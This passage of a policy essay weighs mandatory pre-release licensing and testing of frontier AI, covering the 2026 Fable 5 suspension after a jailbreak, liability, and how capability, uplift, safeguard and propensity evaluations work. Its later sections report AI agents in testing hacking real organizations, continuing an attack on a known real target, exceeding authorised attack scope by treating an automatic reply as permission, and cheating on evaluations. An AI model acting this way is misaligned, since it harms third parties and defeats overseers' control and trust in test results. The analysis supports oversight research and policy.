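| Harm if a dangerous model gets out | $50 billion | below about $26 billion |
| Cost of a month's delay | $100 million | above about $193 million |
| Chance that a harmless model fails | 10% | above about 51% |

On average, review prevents $500 million of harm (2% × 50% × $50 billion). It costs about $259 million, of which $200 million comes from the two-month wait and about $59 million from false alarms (98% × 10% × 6 × $100 million). Review is therefore worth having. The last column, which changes one input at a time, shows that false alarms matter little here because the two-month wait makes up most of the cost.

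Each side can argue for lowering one of these inputs. The 50% should include only dangers that the developer's own tests would have missed or that the developer would have ignored, so it should be lower for companies that already test carefully. The loss from delay should include only the new model's advantage over the one already on sale. People waiting for a new chatbot can use the old one, unlike patients waiting for the first treatment for a disease.

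The larger disagreement is about outcomes that are very unlikely and very bad. Suppose both sides accept a 2% chance of a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage. Review would prevent $50 million of that on average, so it isn't worth the $259 million it costs. Now suppose there is also a one in 2,000 chance that the model helps someone start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. If review is equally good at catching that danger, it prevents another $250 million on average and is worth its cost. At one chance in 10,000, it prevents only another $50 million, and the government shouldn't require it. Even 1,000 releases without an epidemic would be unsurprising at either rate, so experience wouldn't settle the disagreement soon.

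Opponents mostly write about software flaws, slow officials and lost benefits, and seldom estimate the cost of a catastrophe. They have good reason to distrust the calculation, since a large enough imaginary disaster can justify any rule. The calculation also assumes that reviewers can recognize the danger. If they caught only one epidemic in 100, review would prevent $5 million of that harm, even at the higher probability. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) takes roughly this view, arguing that if developers can't predict how their own models will fail, a government certificate offers at most a false sense of security.

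### Who controls the gate

Thierer and Chilson expect a regulator of one industry to end up serving it, because neither the agency nor the established companies want newcomers to disrupt them. Companies that help write the rules can also make them expensive for rivals. This worry is fair, but a startup that can't afford a safety review almost certainly can't afford to train a frontier model. Regulatory capture is a greater danger for companies slightly behind the leaders and for developers who give their models away, especially if officials later extend the rules to smaller models.

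They also argued that judging AI in cars, music and policing requires unrelated kinds of expertise, so a single AI agency would become a regulator of the whole economy. That was a strong objection to the "FDA for algorithms" of 2023, but it is much weaker against a bill that has the National Security Agency test a few models for hacking and weapons.

The risk that a government would abuse approval power for political ends is harder to dismiss. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company asked for contract terms barring their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In May, Castro argued that the dispute would have looked very different if the government could easily hold up a company's releases. ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand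 Washington a Kill Switch* (2026) summarizes a warning the same month from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, about a "kill switch" over speech and innovation. About a month later, the government shut down Anthropic's newest models even though no law required approval before release.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. A few trusted partners got Mythos 5 for defending software. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests about hacking and other dangerous subjects). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that its staff, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking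 the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, soon found a narrower trick that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw its latest model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the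 jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. The letter used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos without permission, including people in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. It said that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a less sympathetic cybersecurity researcher, Peter Girnus, who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

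On 26 June the department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

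The danger may have been slight. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If so, the suspension kept nothing from attackers and illustrates Castro's point about foreign models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though it says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

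### Two readings of the same three weeks

The Cato Institute considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but argued in July that the improvised version applied to Anthropic was worse. The FDA must follow an established process and decide on technical grounds. Anthropic had no public standard to meet, the government published no expert evaluation, and the company got its models back through private negotiation. Cato also thinks other developers will now treat voluntary testing as compulsory for fear of similar treatment, and calls the result "a licensing system in disguise".

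The legal basis was also uncertain, and by 23 June someone had sued. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to nearly all foreigners. Export law covers the release of technology, and a person who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

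A supporter of a licensing statute can accept all of this and still argue that release should require permission. Officials who believe a model is dangerous will look for some power to stop it, so Congress should give them one with published criteria, a deadline and an appeal. The June executive order had disclaimed mandatory licensing only ten days before the letter arrived. An article in Just Security praises the order for creating a government benchmark of dangerous hacking ability, but regrets that the review built on it is not binding. Review before launch would also have been less disruptive, because customers would not yet have been relying on Fable 5. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute. Cato also wants a statute, but a narrow one limited to significant risks, with firm checks on the regulator.

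The episode is better evidence for a clear procedure than for more testing. The American government's testers had tried to break Fable 5 before launch, and Amazon still found a new technique within three days. Officials also had no rule for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the first measure.

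A new statute would achieve little unless it also limited existing powers. If Congress set up a licensing office but left export controls unchanged, an administration that lost an appeal could send another letter under those controls.

### Permission to publish

A licensing statute might also violate the First Amendment. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, the requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. Castro argues that AI models are closer to publishing than to medicine. He notes that even the much narrower system of reviewing books written by former national security officials has caused years of disputes.

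Courts haven't settled whether requiring permission to release an AI model is a prior restraint on speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to export encryption code was one. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final ruling. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A test of whether a model can hack into a power station should also be easier to defend than a test of the political views in its output.

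Even if models are speech, some licensing might be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films but set out conditions under which such a system could be lawful. The censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. A drug-style rule would probably fail this test, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's draft bill would have a better chance, because it requires the Commerce Department to persuade a judge.

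### Paying afterwards

The law usually deals with harmful speech, such as defamation, by letting the victim sue after publication. Many opponents of licensing would rely on lawsuits for AI models too. Lawsuits don't delay a model's release, and they cover harms that no official thought to test for.

In most injury lawsuits, the victim must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under strict liability, the defendant would pay however careful it had been. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, partly because it takes account of a model's benefits to other people. A developer that paid for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit might hold back models that were worth releasing.

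Carelessness is hard to prove when even experts can't say which step in training caused a model to misbehave. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury hear the case without further proof of carelessness if a model behaves much as a human criminal would, or clearly performs less safely than people could legitimately expect.

If a company causes a disaster larger than it can pay for, victims go uncompensated, and the prospect of such a disaster gives the company too little reason to be careful. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could remove the risk for $300 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would gain from the precaution. But the developer can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million and it saves money by doing nothing. The leading companies are now worth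 more than $100 billion, and Anthropic's last funding round valued it at $965 billion, but much of that value would disappear after a catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance helps only up to the amount that insurers will cover. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that suggest a risk of disaster, so that the company pays for the risk while it still has money. That could work for dangers that cause smaller harms first, if those cases reach court.

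Fear of lawsuits keeps engineers from writing down safety concerns, and it may also keep developers from looking for dangers at all. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse". The article calls for officials or neutral experts with the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce those risks.

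## What exactly would be tested, and when

A lithium tablet sold today contains the same active ingredient that the FDA approved in 1970, so the old trials still apply to it. AI testing has no such fixed object, and officials would have to choose what to test. They could ask for tests of the weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), of the weights together with the safeguards and tools that customers get, or of the products that other firms build on them. Or they could examine the company. The same developer could pass one of these tests and fail another.

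### One model at eight stages

Suppose testers give a model the same 50 hacking exercises at several points in its life, each time both with and without its safeguards. The scores in this example are invented.

| Stage | Solved without safeguards | Solved with safeguards | Does the earlier result still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | 4 | None yet | No earlier test |
| Post-training | 20 | None yet | No |
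| Safeguards added | 20 | 1 | Yes for the weights, no for the product |
| Release | 20 | 1, then 3 | Until users find a new trick |
| Update | 24 | 3 | Nobody knows without a new test |
| Better tools | 31 | 4 | No, though the weights are the same |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | 31 | 12 | Not for the safeguards |
| Open release of the weights | 31 or more | 31 or more | Only the first figure, as a minimum |

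A base model has only learned to predict text, and it scores badly on tests partly because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so and rewards it for solving problems. This step once took about 1% of the computing power, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that the share had risen to between 10% and 20%. A regulator who tested only base models would miss much of what makes the finished models dangerous.

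The safeguards then lower the score from 20 to 1. Both scores are correct, but a spy who copied the weights would get the model that scored 20, not the safeguarded version that customers use in the app. If a law requires only "the test result", the developer can submit whichever score it prefers. The lower score is also less likely to hold, because it covers only the tricks that testers tried. Amazon's researchers found a new trick for Fable 5 in three days.

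A model's score can rise without any change to its weights. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, does better on many tasks when it has longer to work on them.

A customer who fine-tunes the model, training it further on their own examples, can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such customers are often poorly equipped to repeat the developer's tests, because they have less expertise and can't see the developer's confidential information. After an open release, anyone can remove the safeguards, so the two scores become the same. The score of 31 is then only a minimum, because people will keep building better tools for the model and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

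### When an update needs a new test

Developers change their systems too often for a full review each time, so the law has to define which changes require one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is close to hopeless. Under a strict definition of a "new model", a developer would have to file paperwork for every minor change, while a looser definition could miss the changes that matter. Thresholds based on the size of the training run have the same problem. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at programming and was almost certainly below that threshold.

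Under a substantial equivalence rule for updates, officials would have to compare at least what the weights can do with the safeguards off, how often the safeguards fail, what the model's tools let it reach, and who can use it. They would need to assess these together because the risks multiply. If each of the four became 20% worse, the expected harm would roughly double (1.2<sup>4</sup> ≈ 2.07), though each change would look minor on its own. Officials should also compare each update with the last version that had a full review, because small changes would add up if they compared it only with the previous update, as happened with metal hip implants.

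Showing that an update is no less safe than the approved version takes a lot of testing. Suppose the approved version complies with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the update complies with 25 of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 0.8 percentage points better to 1.8 points worse. If the rule required only that testers find no statistically significant difference, the update would pass, and a developer could improve its chances of passing by running fewer tests. A better rule would set a margin, such as one percentage point, and require the developer to show that any increase in the failure rate is smaller than that. At the failure rates in this example, that would take about 6,800 requests for each version.

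### Whether a model can be safe on its own

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that regulators should look mostly outside the model. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email may contain only a reminder that a deadline is close and a request to click. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

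Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model concerns ordinary laboratory work, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it. A model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Because any model can be misused, they conclude that testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than whether misuse is possible. Others could then prepare defences, such as better email scanners. They want outsiders to lead this work, since a developer has little reason to discover a misuse that it can't prevent.

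If they are right, a pass mark for release makes little sense, though the tests are still worth running. But their argument is mainly about misuse, and they accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong in any context. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which dangers should be handled in the model and which in the system.

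A stronger reply is that a few abilities are dangerous in nearly any setting. Very few people have an innocent need to make a virus more contagious, and a single bad user could do enormous damage. Developers have better options here than refusing all bioengineering requests. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, lists filtering the training data, changing the training, and adding controls to the finished system. If the filtering works, every product built on the weights starts without the dangerous knowledge. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) favours rules based on who the user is, which could let a verified vaccine laboratory ask questions that the public can't.

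Even filtered weights aren't safe in every setting. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could pose a serious risk.

For a testing law, it matters whether a model is unable to do something or refuses to do it. If it can't do a task even with the best available tools, that result covers most products built on its weights until someone improves the tools or trains the model further. A test that finds only a refusal covers just the system the testers used.

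### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this problem by regulating the developer. In their example, the duties fall on any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Once a pill has left the factory, its maker usually can't make it more dangerous. But a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by failing at something else. A model that runs on its developer's computers is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on continuing work by the company.

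A covered developer might have to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, including those in models still in training. It might also have to disclose any decision likely to make its systems much more capable. Nobody would need to argue about whether an upgraded system was a new model or an old one with new tools. The rules could also cover dangers that no test of a model would find, such as an employee sabotaging the safety systems or a foreign government stealing a research secret. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, and mention options ranging from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants.

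One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to look through such arrangements, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. But if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a smaller company could train one for far less than $1 billion, and they admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this problem. Customers who fine-tune someone else's model would usually not be covered either.

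Regulators would also have to decide what counts as the same model when they want to block one. The FDA can refuse one drug without closing the company. If a developer's report revealed a dangerous model, officials would need to order it off the market and specify whether the order covered a lightly retrained copy under another name. This question comes up less often under a company-based law, because it arises only after someone has found a problem.

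### What happened before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), Rick Korzekwa complained that many policy proposals failed to confront the realities of creating powerful AI safely. In the summer of 2026, three organizations disclosed that models had attacked or tried to deceive outsiders during testing.

OpenAI's case was the largest. From 11 to 13 July, agents in its internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended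 to release.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and published the results on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In six runs, beginning in April, models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The test machines had internet access by mistake, although the models' instructions said there was none. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

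Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 4 August that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during its testing (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access allowed and the developers' filters deliberately off. The actions occurred in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The investigation found no resulting harm, though in the most serious case this was because a maintainer of a public software project refused to accept malicious code.

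A mandatory test before release would have missed the main OpenAI model, because nobody was going to submit it. The other models might have passed. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, and if so, a test of the finished product would have found nothing wrong. Some of the models were already available to customers in a safer form.

All three incidents happened during the kind of dangerous-capability tests that supporters of compulsory testing want the law to require, and one of the testers was a government body. A law that required more of these tests without rules for containing them could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

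Anthropic's account lends support to both sides of the argument about whether safety depends on the model or its surroundings. The models had internet access by mistake, and without it they would have done no harm. But they also behaved differently from one another. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns that a handful of uncontrolled cases can't show that newer models are better.

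### Regulating the experiment

Drug law deals with dangers that arise before a drug's release by regulating the trials. The FDA reviews the plan for a trial in advance and can halt the trial once it is under way. If a participant has an unexpected, life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, the company must tell the agency within seven days.

An AI version might require a containment plan before any dangerous test and a prompt report if a model escaped containment. A duty to report might have helped at OpenAI, where an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access around that time, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how agents had been communicating. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*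 (Axios, 2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Outside officials might have taken them more seriously if someone at OpenAI had recognized the May events as reportable.

An official investigator could also have chosen what to examine. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded May.

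Officials couldn't review AI experiments one by one, the way the FDA reviews clinical trials. Anthropic's search alone involved more runs than they could have reviewed. Instead, they would have to approve a company's test facilities and procedures, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

On 31 July the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and dozens of other organizations asked Congress to examine whether the development and testing of frontier models need stronger legal safeguards (*An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026)). On 10 August, 19 House members asked the Speaker to call the heads of the largest AI companies to public hearings (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026)).

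A check at release would still be useful. Release gives millions of people access to a model, including criminals who will work hard to misuse it, and the harm from the three incidents was limited. It would be sensible to add an earlier check, before a developer first lets a powerful agent run with real tools inside the company. Requiring permission at that point would hinder safety researchers, who also need to use a model to study it. Requiring companies to notify the regulator and follow enforceable containment rules would interfere less, and would cover models they never plan to sell.

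### What a domestic rule can't reach

A model can be stolen before it is approved for release. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so the higher score in the table is the relevant one from the day training ends. Security rules therefore need to apply before release, though they would not help if the thief took a valuable training method instead and used it to build a different model.

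Testing before release matters most when a model is released openly, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. The developer also loses a useful defence against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company hosting a model can review all of an account's requests and spot misuse that no single request would reveal.

But the test should measure what the release adds to tools that people already have. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws, but substantial risk when used to make intimate images without consent. Their judgement about software flaws now looks out of date. OpenAI says its agents can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and that open models will soon be able to do the same. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells access to closed models, but the Hugging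 Face attack makes the warning hard to dismiss.

An American approval requirement can't stop a foreign developer from publishing its model's weights. Carpenter and Ezell see some hope in the history of drug regulation, where Europe began with looser rules than the United States and moved towards the American ones, although many people would have expected the reverse. But foreign drug makers had a strong reason to accept American standards, because they wanted to sell to Americans. A developer that gives its model away has much less to lose from an American ban. Officials could forbid American cloud companies to host the model, which would stop most businesses from using it, but a criminal with enough hardware could still run it.

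Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that, if dangerous abilities spread to models anyone can download, strict limits on possessing those models would work without close international coordination. They also worry about the effect on personal liberty. They would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence. This kind of defence doesn't depend on other countries' cooperation, and neither do the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, which can catch a phishing message whichever country's model wrote it.

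## What a required test would have to measure

A law that requires a test has to specify what the test measures. A regulator could measure what a model can do, how much it adds to what people can do without it, how well its safeguards hold, or what it tends to do when it could act otherwise. Under a benefit-risk standard, the regulator would also need to measure the model's benefits. Researchers published figures on all five in 2026, but none of those figures is an estimate of harm.

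### What a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance by finding the most effective prompts, tools and extra training, a process called elicitation.

AISI measures hacking ability on simulated company networks. Taking over one of them, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished in six of ten attempts.

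Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 11% to 60% for the first version and about 31% to 83% for the later one. The later version also solved another simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence because no model had solved it before.

The score also depends on how much text the tester lets the model process. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. A law would have to set this allowance, or a developer that wanted a low score could stop the test early.

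The Last Ones, a test network, was easier to attack than most real networks of its kind because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to get in. In December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). If Congress had made Zero Energy the official test by statute, its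 results would no longer have distinguished the two best models.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats to the result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

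GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one serious hacking test but did less well on another, in which the security firm Irregular gives models real, current software to attack. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but that no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets.

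To turn either score into an estimate of harm, a regulator would need to know how many criminals will use the model, which networks they will attack and how quickly the owners will respond. Carpenter and Ezell use the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list possible events but can't assign them probabilities. AISI can estimate how likely a model is to complete an attack that someone has started, but it can't estimate how likely anyone is to start one.

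### What a model adds

Marginal uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the tools they already had. The most direct way to measure it is a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the leading AI models as well as the internet. The others had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received safety training and goals, but no instructions on how to reach them. The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless kind of virus used in gene therapy.

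Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the lower rates they found, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned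 comparison.

The trial also suggests that written tests can overstate how much models help novices in practice. Hong and colleagues note that leading models outperform experts on written biology questions, but the models often gave the trial's participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

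In December 2025 the British government announced that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "previously … out of reach" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The trial's main result doesn't support that claim, though the trial doesn't rule it out for some tasks.

This trial differs greatly from a biological attack, in ways that could make it overstate or understate the risk. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would stop many real attackers. But they were mostly undergraduates with four hours of AI training, using models from mid-2025, and a determined group with a newer model might do much better. Hong and colleagues say their result shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate.

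Marginal uplift can also change while the model stays the same. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because AISI finds that these models trail the best ones by four to six months. Once that happens, Astra will add very little to what attackers already have. A model could therefore fail an uplift test one year and pass it the next because other developers had released dangerous models.

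### Whether the safeguards hold

Testers can measure safeguards by how often they stop an attack or by how long an expert needs to defeat them. AISI has used the second method. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, its staff needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, but they got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

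OpenAI reported results of the first kind in September 2026 in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a document describing its tests of the model. One set of tests covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of someone else's AI agent. An automated attacker wrote the hidden instructions, and testers counted how often the agent ignored them. The system card reports that the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

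An increase of 3.56 percentage points cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have needed 18 attempts for an even chance of success against the weaker defence and about 330 against the stronger one. Needing 330 attempts could discourage a person typing by hand, but a program could send that many emails in a few minutes.

OpenAI used a stricter measure for attempts to talk the model itself into giving dangerous help. The attacker can try repeatedly and learn from each reply, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. A legal test should do the same and fix the number of attempts, because a safeguard that withstands ten attempts may fail when an attacker makes ten thousand.

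OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the results probably underestimate the product's protection. They could also overestimate it, because the tests include only attacks that OpenAI's own attackers produced. In February AISI published an automated technique that, according to its summary, generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A regulator would need its own attackers and the right to use methods that the developer hadn't seen.

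Safeguards can also get worse from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it disclosed in the system card that early tests had found the model easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. OpenAI then made it refuse more high-risk requests. Thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but thinks the change only partly fixed the problem.

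Models that anyone can download need a different test because users can remove their filters. In October, AISI tested whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data could make openly released protein models safer. It found the method effective and selective, but the protection might not survive fine-tuning. Testing only the model as released would have missed that weakness.

### What a model does unasked

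A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it could act otherwise. In September 2026 AISI reported the results of a simulated security test of three OpenAI models, with limits on what they were allowed to attack. The filters that normally block such attacks were off. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside those limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

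Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI's own results rank the two newer models in the opposite order. The company simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's programming work and counted cases of serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol.

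Both results could be correct. OpenAI looked at everyday programming, while AISI drew on earlier incidents to create a situation in which models might misbehave. A propensity score is a rate for one kind of situation, so a regulator also needs to know how often that situation occurs. At the rate OpenAI found, Astra would produce about 630 serious cases per million programming tasks. AISI's 29.2% can't be scaled up this way because nobody knows how often real users put Astra in a similar position. Astra may also have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its result.

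Testers also have to define misbehaviour in advance. The agents that attacked real targets during AISI's testing in July had internet access but no explicit instructions about how they could use it. OpenAI notes that AISI identified this as a possible contributing cause. A developer facing a legal penalty would argue that its model had only misunderstood vague instructions.

A model's tendency to break rules can distort its capability score. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test may look better at the intended task than it is.

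### What good a model does

Under a benefit-risk standard, the regulator would also have to measure the model's benefits. Developers already publish a lot of evidence on this, usually as performance results. OpenAI's internal test GDPval v2, for instance, uses long pieces of work from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

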